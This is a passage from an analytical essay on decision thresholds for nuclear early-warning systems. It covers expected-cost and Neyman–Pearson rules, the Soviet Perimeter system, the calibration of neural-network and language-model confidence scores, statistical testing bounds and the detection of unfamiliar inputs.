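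These sums include an attack that the designers have only assumed. The real record has no attacks and therefore no misses, so the weight on misses has no effect, however large it is. Suppose designers have 10,000 quiet readings from the earlier sensor, the highest of them 3.9. Thresholds of 4, 6 and 100 all produce no false alarms and no misses on this record. Yet if readings in a real attack average 3, a threshold of 4 would miss 84% of attacks, a threshold of 6 would miss 99.9%, and a threshold of 100 would miss them all. Any adjustment that silences every past false alarm also looks perfect on the record, which cannot show how many real attacks the adjusted detector would miss.

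In the Neyman–Pearson approach, designers cap the false-alarm rate and then look for the rule with the lowest miss rate within that cap. If they know both curves, the best rule is again a cut on the likelihood ratio. The approach is attractive when the base rate and cost ratio are unknown, because designers don't have to state either.

A cap on the false-alarm rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. On the earlier sensor, a cap of 0.1% puts the threshold at a reading of 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is 118 and the sensor misses 54% of real events. By the expected-cost rule, that threshold is right on an ordinary day only if a miss is about 309 times as bad as a false alarm. On a day with a 1% chance of attack, it is right only if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm. A fixed cap therefore implies a different judgment whenever the base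 rate changes.

Designers can check a cap on false alarms against quiet data alone, but finding the rule that misses the fewest events requires examples of those events. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) work with samples of both, and point out that a classifier that meets the cap on one set of quiet data may exceed it on another if quiet conditions have changed. A new satellite or an unfamiliar type of rocket test could cause such a change.

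*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) presents an algorithm that caps the rates of both false alarms and missed events, and can abstain in doubtful cases. If the data used to set its decision limits lack examples of either events or non-events, it abstains on every input. Early-warning records contain no real nuclear attack to support a verdict, so the algorithm would always abstain unless its users accepted simulated attacks as examples.

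### How a deadline changes the costs

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. In practice an officer or a president can also wait, which brings in more information but uses up time.

Suppose the probability of attack has reached 99.5%, and the loss is 100 units for a false launch and 1 unit for a failure to respond. Launching now has an expected loss of 0.5, and never launching has an expected loss of 0.995. Now suppose a radar report due in five minutes will show whether the attack is real. If it is, there is a 20% chance that waiting will make a response impossible. The expected loss from waiting is 0.995 × 0.2, or about 0.2, so waiting is the best choice even though the probability is above the 99% threshold.

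With these figures, launching immediately is better than waiting only if the probability of a real attack is above 500/501, or 99.8%. As the deadline approaches, the chance of losing the ability to respond rises towards 100%, and the threshold falls towards 99%. A threshold fixed at either level would therefore be wrong some of the time. In practice, a radar report would also leave some doubt, and the less information it can add, the weaker the reason to wait for it.

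The harm from a miss depends on how much would survive an attack. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American land-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. If surviving weapons reduced the harm from not launching on warning from 1 unit to 0.1, the final threshold would rise from 99% to 99.9%. A state that expected to lose its whole arsenal would have a lower threshold. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states with such fears are also the most likely to accept risky automation.

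### Different thresholds for different steps

A warning system can take several steps before anyone launches a missile, and each step has its own costs. The table uses invented cost ratios to show how widely the thresholds for these steps differ.

| Step | Assumed cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, ordinary day | Likelihood ratio needed, 1% day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
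| Alert bomber crews | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Bring the president into a conference | 1 to 100 | 1% | 365 | 1 |
| Send bombers into the air, with the option of recall | 1 to 1 | 50% | 36,500 | 99 |
| Launch missiles | 100 to 1 | 99% | 3,650,000 | 9,900 |

An alarm from the detector in the worked example, with a likelihood ratio of 999, would justify the first two steps on an ordinary day and the first three on the 1% day, but not a missile launch on either day. Where the required ratio is 1 or less, the crisis alone justifies the step, even without an alarm.

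Some real procedures follow this pattern, such as Strategic Air Command's old instruction to alert bomber crews on any indication of attack. Falcone and colleagues report that a warning of "medium or high confidence" is enough to convene the president and advisers, the same wording used in the 1977 notification table. A conference has less serious consequences than a launch, so medium confidence can be a sensible requirement for convening one.

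Reversible steps still have drawbacks. Frequent alerts tire crews and may make them slower to respond to a real one. An adversary who sees bombers taking off may prepare to attack, which would raise the base rate of attacks. The harm assigned to a false alarm at one step should therefore include its effect on the steps that follow.

Falcone and colleagues want to make the order to retaliate reversible. They support "decide-under-attack", a proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. Under it, the president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, then cancel the order if the warning proved false. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact with the forces. During the delay, officers could check whether more sensors agreed or whether weapons had landed.

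The effect on the threshold depends on how reliably a president could cancel an order. If cancellation failed once in 1,000 times, the expected harm from a mistaken order would drop from 100 units to 0.1, and the threshold for giving it would drop from 99% to 9%. If cancellation failed once in 10 times, the threshold would be 91%. A lower threshold would also lead to more orders, each with some chance of going wrong.

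The greatest danger is that a single cause could both produce the false warning and prevent its cancellation. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake signals in several systems and then disrupt communications. They argue that other channels would remain intact during a false warning, since no weapons would have landed, and that the delay would give the president time to use those channels.

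A state can also wait until warheads explode before deciding how to respond. Nuclear explosions on its territory are far stronger evidence of an attack than tracks on a screen, so waiting removes nearly all the risk of responding to a false alarm. But in a real attack, the state would lose whatever the first warheads destroy, which might include its leadership.

### Perimeter and the case for rigid rules

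The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once officials had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

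Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Some described a version that would launch missiles without any human decision, while others said the leadership had rejected that design as too dangerous. More recent accounts support the version with officers in the bunker. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait. On his account, Perimeter used a fixed rule to make it easier to absorb a strike rather than launch on warning.

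There are good general arguments for fixed rules. Engineers can test a rule in advance, auditors can check whether operators followed it, and a computer can apply it in a fraction of a second. A rule written in peacetime is harder to bend when people are frightened. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation has a long record in airliners and nuclear power plants, where it can improve reliability in predictable conditions. They add that it often performs poorly in new situations, because it can follow only the rules it has.

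Some of these advantages don't require a single fixed cut. A government could write down the costs of each step and a separate likelihood-ratio cut for each level of crisis, and auditors could check that schedule too. Its weak point would be the choice of crisis level. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. A similar bias in judging the base rate would lower the cut when caution mattered most.

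Deterrence provides a different argument for rigidity. Two drivers heading towards each other in a game of chicken each want the other to swerve, and one of them can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. In the same way, a leader who lets a machine carry out a nuclear threat may make the threat more believable, because the leader can no longer back down. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, since newer weapons leave less time to respond to a first strike.

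Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automation affects the credibility of a nuclear threat in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin kept the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The first experiment, with 800 members of the public, found that automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line Putin had set, compared with 10.9% without it. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people and more cautious wording, again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

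In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament put the probability of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for automated threats, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made the threats more credible, but doesn't mention the null result among MPs.

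Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that to an adversary, and the threat would not deter an adversary who did not believe it. Former Soviet officials acknowledged Perimeter to American interviewers only in the early 1990s, so it could have had little effect as a public threat during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch. In their first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points.

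An adversary who knows the threshold may respond by avoiding an attack, keeping its activity just below the line, or trying to set off false alarms. Past data can't show how often the adversary would do each if the rule is new.

Committing to automatic launch is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than its errors cause. Suppose an automatic launch rule cut the yearly chance of attack from 1% to 0.5%, preventing one attack every 200 years on average. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as an attack, the rule does more good than harm only if it launches by mistake less than once every 200 years on average. The detector in the worked example gives a false alarm about every 2.7 years, more than 70 times too often.

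## Can a confidence score be read as a probability?

The expected-cost rule works only if the number that officers compare with the threshold is the probability of an attack. Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.999 means 99.9% certainty only if the detector is calibrated. Engineers can check calibration well for common events but hardly at all for an event that has never happened.

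### How to measure calibration

A detector that gives each input *X* a score *s*(*X*) is perfectly calibrated if

P(attack | *s*(*X*) = *s*) = *s* for every value of *s*.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general definition of calibration for systems that choose between several answers. A share *p* of the answers a system gives with confidence *p* should be correct, so about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

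Real data rarely contain many cases with exactly the same score. Researchers therefore sort cases into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated system follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many cases are in each bin, so a point on the diagonal may represent thousands of cases or only three.

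The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of cases in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a system is 88% accurate in a bin of 800 cases with an average confidence of 0.90, and 50% accurate in a bin of 200 cases with an average confidence of 0.60. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.036. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap between accuracy and average confidence in any bin, here 0.10. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses.

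A system with a perfect ECE can still be useless. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out that a system that gives the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the yearly chance of attack is 1%, as assumed earlier, a system with no sensors would be perfectly calibrated if it reported a 1 in 36,500 chance of attack every day.

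### Why the average says little about rare events

If an attack occurs in one of every million cases, a detector that always reports "no attack" with 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.000001. The table compares three detectors under the 1% assumption. The second and third raise the same alarms as the detector in the earlier worked example and differ only in the score they give an alarm. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

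| Detector | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.0000274 |
| Scores alarms 0.999 and other days 0 | 0.0010 | 0.97 | 0.0010 |
| Scores alarms 0.027 and other days 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.0000267 |

The second detector's ECE of 0.1% is lower than any that Guo and colleagues report in their main comparison, before or after correction. Yet only 2.7% of its alarms are real, not the 99.9% we would expect from its score. The ECE is still low because it is an average over all days, and alarms occur on only about one day in a thousand.

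The Brier score penalises the second detector, but it gives nearly the same score to the third detector, which is useful and well calibrated, as to the one that never raises an alarm. Ovadia and colleagues list this insensitivity to rare events among its drawbacks. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to a detector that assigned zero probability to an attack, but only once an attack has occurred.

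The largest gap is the most informative measure here, but estimating it requires outcomes. If a record contains no attacks, every alarm in it is false, and it cannot show whether the right score for an alarm is 0.027 or 0.0027.

### How scores become miscalibrated

Training a neural network usually means reducing a loss that depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing its confidence closer to 1. Guo and colleagues found that this can improve accuracy on new cases while making the probabilities worse. When classifying small pictures into 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

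They also found a simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one number fitted on separate data. It reduced the 16.5% to 1.3%, but the test pictures came from the same source as those used to fit the number.

Ovadia and colleagues then tested calibration on changed data by applying 80 distortions, such as blur and noise, to the kinds of pictures that networks had learned to classify. On one set of pictures, half the distortions gave an uncorrected network an ECE above 0.127, and a quarter gave it an ECE above 0.288. Temperature scaling lowered these figures to 0.049 and 0.180, but it helped less as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave lower figures, 0.037 and 0.110. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

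Newer image models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent designs were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Distorted pictures lowered accuracy more than confidence, so the original underconfidence partly offset the shift toward overconfidence. Correcting a model on familiar pictures removed that offset. For another model, EVA, every correction method worsened calibration at the two most severe levels of distortion.

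Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) and tested them on real changes in the data, such as images from a different hospital scanner or a new location. Models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated, and averaging several models improved calibration too. For single models, it also helped to add a few unrelated pictures to the data used to correct the confidence scores. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data, so a designer has to decide in advance which matters more.

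Satellite images are closer to missile warning. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image networks on tasks such as classifying land cover. On clear images the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under simulated cloud of medium severity it exceeded 0.2 for all but one network, while average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Nearly all the networks became overconfident, and the effect was stronger in those trained on satellite or aerial images than in those trained on ordinary photographs.

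Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several classifiers fixed the problem. A different statistical method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The clouds were artificial and the task was not missile detection, so the figures do not apply to infrared warning satellites. But they show that a network can look well calibrated on clear images and lose most of that calibration after an ordinary change in the weather.

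### The confidence that language models state

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that would read intelligence reports and produce scored alerts. If software of this kind uses a language model, the model's stated confidence could matter in warning systems. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

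*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, asked to answer questions and state their confidence, averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The error depended on the difficulty of the task. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the actual chance of success was 9.6%. On easy tests, most models were underconfident, so subtracting nine points from every confidence score would make some scores less accurate.

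ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, so newer systems may do better, although the worst score, 0.367, came from one of the more recent models in the test.

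Some of the missing information may already be inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is correct, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced the calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

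Better results on such benchmarks would still not show how to read a very high score. Two hundred questions are too few to distinguish 99.9% accuracy from 99.99%. Models also tend to give round numbers. In the age-at-death test, chat models did so 91% of the time and reasoning models 61%. A system that reports whole percentages cannot express the difference between a chance of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

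### Correcting a score for the base rate

A score from a model trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet cases needs correcting for the real base rate. Suppose such a model gives an input a score of 0.999.

Write *b* for the share of attacks in the training data, *b*′ for the base rate in use, *p* for the model's score and *p*′ for the corrected probability. Then

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)].

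This formula applies Bayes' rule twice. The first bracket is the odds according to the model. The second removes the odds built into the training data, which leaves the likelihood ratio, and the third applies the odds of the event on an actual day. With *p* = 0.999, *b* = 0.5 and *b*′ = 1/36,500, the corrected odds are 999 × 1 × 1/36,499, or 0.027, which is a probability of about 2.7%.

Small differences between high scores become large after the correction:

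| Score on the half-and-half data | Likelihood ratio | Corrected probability on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.27% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 2.7% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 21.5% |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 73% |

Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than one percentage point, which would hardly affect the ECE, but after correction for the base rate the second is about 80 times the first. A score of exactly 1, which software can produce by rounding, corresponds to infinite odds, so the correction leaves it at 100% whatever the base rate.

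The formula holds only if real attacks and quiet days resemble those in the training data, and a simulation may misrepresent either. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.999 to 99.9% of simulated attacks and 0.1% of simulated quiet days, but the simulation omitted a natural condition that produces the same score on another 1% of real quiet days. The likelihood ratio then falls from 999 to about 91, and the corrected probability of an attack is 0.25%. If real attacks also differ from the simulated ones, the score may never reach 0.999 during an attack.

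### What testing can establish

Trials without errors can put an upper limit on an error rate. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *e* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A system with a higher error rate would have had more than a 95% chance of making at least one error in the test, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

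Showing that a false-alarm rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million trials. The trials also have to be new, because recordings no longer count as evidence once engineers have adjusted the detector until it passes them.

A sensor that takes one look every ten seconds takes more than three million a year, but errors on neighbouring looks are rarely independent. If conditions change only from day to day, a year provides closer to 365 independent trials, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.8% of days. Testing the worked example's rate of one false alarm per thousand quiet days would then take 3,000 days without a false alarm, or more than eight years.

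Only real events count as trials when estimating the miss rate. The Space Force's proof-of-concept study of its false-track filter used more than 100,000 tracks, and the filter discarded no real events, according to Sodders. How much this result proves depends on how many of the tracks were real, and the announcement did not give that number. If the study had one real track for every 1,200 false ones, the natural ratio, it included about 83 real tracks. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 3/83, or 3.6%.

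At about 65 real events a year, a filter that missed 3.6% of them would miss two or three a year. The filter may be far better than that. If the developers deliberately included many more real tracks, the upper bound on its miss rate could be very low, such as 0.006% with 50,000 tracks. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 real tracks, or 46 years' worth at that rate of events.

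Those tracks would come from tests, space launches and regional wars. Developers can run three million simulated nuclear attacks and find no misses, but the one-in-a-million bound on the miss rate then applies only to simulated attacks. More runs would not show how closely those attacks resemble real ones.

### Four ways to repair a score

Temperature scaling moves scores toward or away from 0.5 without changing their ranking. For a detector that chooses between two outcomes, it divides the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature. Guo and colleagues choose the *T* that best fits a separate set of data, which they assume comes from the same source as later cases. Nearly all the cases that determine *T* have ordinary scores, but *T* also changes the rare, extreme ones. With *T* = 1.5, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.99, and the chance of attack after the base-rate correction falls from 2.7% to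 0.27%. Finding out which figure is right would require data on attacks with very high scores.

Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that the frequency of events never falls as the score rises. It fits a series of rising steps, which can follow any rising shape, and replaces each score with the frequency of events at that level. Xu and Sankar used the method to turn the likelihood ratio from microphones on a vehicle's roof into a risk figure, with an ECE of 0.034. The calibration worked almost as well at a junction the system had not encountered, though the part that recognised vehicle sounds did not transfer.

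Their recordings contained enough hidden vehicles to estimate a frequency at each step. Early-warning records contain no attacks, so isotonic regression would assign every score a probability of zero. On simulated data, if every case on the top step is an attack, the method gives that step a probability of exactly 1, which the base-rate formula cannot reduce.

Extreme-value extrapolation estimates how often quiet readings will exceed a level that nobody has yet recorded. It fits a curve to the highest readings and extends it. For readings above a high level *u*, the usual curve is

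P(reading above *u* + *y* | reading above *u*) = (1 + *ky* / *c*)^(−1/*k*),

where *c* sets the scale and *k* sets how slowly the tail dies away. When *k* is 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*c*).

Suppose engineers have 100,000 quiet readings, 100 of them above *u*, and want the false-alarm rate for a threshold ten scale units above *u*. If *k* is 0, the rate is one in 22 million readings. If *k* is 0.1, it is about one in a million, and if *k* is 0.2, it is one in 243,000. With only 100 high readings, the standard error of *k* is about 0.1, so the engineers cannot reliably tell which of these rates is right. The method also assumes that future high readings will have the same causes as past ones, but a new fault can produce readings that could not be predicted from the old tail. Quiet readings also cannot be used to estimate how often the detector will miss a real event.

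Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming any particular curve. It compares a new case with *n* earlier cases whose true labels are known, and assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if all were drawn from the same pool. If the *n* earlier cases are all attacks, a new attack has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring lower than all of them. A system that dismisses only inputs scoring below every known attack will therefore miss at most that share of attacks on average.

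Keeping misses to one in a thousand by this method requires 999 known attacks. With no known attacks, the bound on the miss rate is 1/1, or 100%, so the method can never rule out an attack. Engineers do have data for limiting false alarms. Alarming only when a reading exceeds all of 999,999 quiet readings keeps the average false alarm rate to one in a million. This takes fewer readings than the three million above because the one-in-a-million rate is an average over all the sets of readings engineers might have collected. The rate for the set they actually have may be higher.

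A simpler form of conformal prediction guarantees only that, say, 99% of all verdicts will include the right answer. When attacks are rarer than one case in a hundred, a system can meet that guarantee by always answering "no attack". The assumption of exchangeability may also fail in a crisis, when other countries move forces and run exercises that do not appear in data from quiet periods.

### Numerical limits on accidental launch

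Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They argue that a promise to keep a human in control does not show that the risk is low, because operators may trust a wrong output or have no time to check it. This limit would apply to any mixture of people, old computers and AI, and each state could choose how to meet it.

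They take nuclear power regulation as their model. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Regulators cannot confirm such a low rate by waiting for accidents, so they use event trees. Each tree starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Regulators then multiply the probabilities along each path to an accident.

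Testing the launch limit directly would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Intercontinental missiles have been in service for roughly 65 years with no accidental launch, which supports an upper bound on the probability of about 4.5% a year, some 450,000 times the proposed limit. Any argument that a system meets the limit therefore has to come from an event tree.

Saltini and Pan sketch a chain of failures that begins with an AI system generating false threat data. Suppose this happens once a year, backup systems fail to catch it one time in 100, operators then fail to catch it one time in 100, and a leader then orders a launch one time in 1,000. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 10,000,000 a year. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 trials without a failure would support each 1-in-100 figure, and 3,000 would support the 1-in-1,000 figure. This is far more practical than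 the 30 million years without a launch needed to support the combined figure directly.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have failed. Invented data that fool the backup systems may also be unusually convincing to operators. If both fail together in one case in 1,000, the total rises to ten times the limit. The tree also has to include every way an accident can start, because the calculated risk leaves out any omitted cause, however likely. No one can run 3,000 realistic trials of a leader's decision, since participants in an exercise know that no missiles are coming.

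Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They write that such methods have trouble with human and organisational factors, and they would keep layered safeguards as well as the limit. States may also find that they cannot quantify the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest risk they can achieve is too high. Saltini and Pan think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

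A numerical limit is more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If backup systems let through 50 of 1,000 invented threats in a test, their failure rate is about 5%, five times the figure in the tree. The design then needs another safeguard or a smaller role for AI. A test with no failures would support the figure for backup systems against threats of that kind, but the total would still depend on the branches nobody could test.

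## What does a detector do with an event unlike its training data?

Missile-warning software could pass every available test and then receive an input of a kind that nobody had recorded or simulated.

Inputs can differ from the training data in three ways. First, an input may be a rare event of a known kind, such as the launch of a missile type that appears only twice in the records. Designers then have too few examples, but they can collect more or give the existing ones extra weight.

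A detector may also receive a known kind of event under new conditions, such as a familiar missile seen by a new satellite or through unusual cloud. The right answer is the same, but the measurements differ from those in the training data. For example, artificial cloud ruined the calibration of image networks in tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

Finally, the event may be of a new kind, such as an equipment fault or natural phenomenon that the designers never considered. Standard tests of out-of-distribution detection concentrate on new kinds. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, adds tests in which a good system should still recognise known kinds under new conditions. A system sensitive enough to flag new kinds of event may also flag familiar ones in unusual weather.

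### A fixed list of answers

Most neural-network classifiers compute a raw output *f*ₖ for each possible answer *k* and convert these outputs into confidences with a formula called softmax:

confidence in answer *k* = e^(*f*ₖ) / Σ e^(*f*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all the answers, so a network with the answers "missile" and "no missile" must divide 100% between them whatever the input is. "No missile" is correct for everything that isn't a missile, but the network learned that answer from particular examples, such as clouds and fires, and could give either answer for an input unlike any of them. Adding the answer "something else" would require examples of it, and those examples would leave out other possibilities.

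The earlier sensor's readings average 0 when all is quiet and 3 in a real event. A reading of 10 has a likelihood ratio of about 120 billion in favour of a real event, so a classifier with only these two explanations would be almost certain of one. Yet the reading fits both explanations extremely badly. Only about one real event in 800 billion would produce a reading that high, and quiet conditions are even less likely to produce one.

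A third explanation could be an electrical fault that affects one reading in a million and is equally likely to produce any value from 0 to 100. Even if half of all readings came from real events, a fault would be about 2,000 times as likely as a real event to have caused the reading of 10.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a very common type of neural network has the same problem (*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, 2018). Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The proof has four steps.

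1. Each part of the network is either linear or made of straight pieces. The whole network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region it is linear. The raw output for answer *k* is *v*ₖ · *x* + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed for that region.
2. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number α, so that it moves away from zero in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can't enter it again. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
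3. In that final region, the raw output for answer *k* is α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ. The answer with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax converts a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%. If there are two answers and the lead is 0.5α, the confidence is 62% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 10. When α is 100, it differs from 100% by less than one part in a billion billion.

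The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two answers have identical weights *v*ₖ in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem does not specify which answer will receive the high confidence, so a warning system given a very unusual input could report either an attack or no attack with near-certainty.

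They also measured how much the values in random noise images had to be enlarged before each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour pictures. Temperature scaling does not prevent this overconfidence, because dividing the top score's lead by a fixed number only slows its growth as the values increase. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because confidence in these cases is high.

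The theorem does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit. But when Hein and colleagues brought the enlarged noise back within that limit, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Real sensors have limits too, so the risk depends partly on how far their range extends beyond the training data.

Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, base their outputs on an input's distance from stored points. They give every answer about the same confidence when the input is far from all of those points. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise. For a network trained on ten categories of small colour pictures, this reduced average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten answers. Average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80% to 26.3%, but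 it stayed at 76.4% on pictures that resembled the training set and came from different categories.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Designers can add a second score that measures how familiar an input is and flag inputs that score too low. The simplest version uses the classifier's highest softmax confidence as the score. This adds almost no computation, but it misses unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence.

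An energy score uses the raw outputs, *f*ₖ, before softmax discards their overall size. It is based on log Σ e^(*f*ₖ), which is usually larger for familiar inputs. Suppose one input has raw outputs of 10 and 5, and another has 2 and −3. Softmax gives both a top confidence of 99.3%, but their energy-based scores are about 10 and 2. But raw outputs can also become very large for inputs far from the training data, which can make those inputs look familiar.

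Another method measures how far an input is from the training examples in feature space, the set of numbers that an inner layer of the network produces for each input. Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, adjusts for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. For the one-number sensor, it is the number of standard deviations from each average. A reading of 10 is 7 standard deviations from the event average and 10 from the quiet average, so this method would flag it. But in a large network, the inner layer may have discarded the feature that makes an input unusual.

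Designers can also train several networks separately and flag inputs on which they disagree. But the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they may have the same gaps. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI weather models from different developers tended to make errors on the same events. They suggest that biases in the shared training data may be the reason.

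### Inputs near to and far from the training data

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure what share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this measure, FPR95, as one of the two most widely used. The other, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one.

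The table gives results from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) for a recent network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The last two columns show the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar.

| Unfamiliar images | Distance from training data | Flag uses highest confidence | Flag uses highest raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 62% | 53% |
| NINCO | Near | 45% | 35% |
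| Textures | Far | 49% | 41% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 26% | 18% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 11% | 6% |

Unfamiliar images close to the training data were generally harder to detect, though the Textures dataset was an exception. On NINCO, the flag based on highest confidence accepted nearly half the unfamiliar images, despite an AUROC of 88%.

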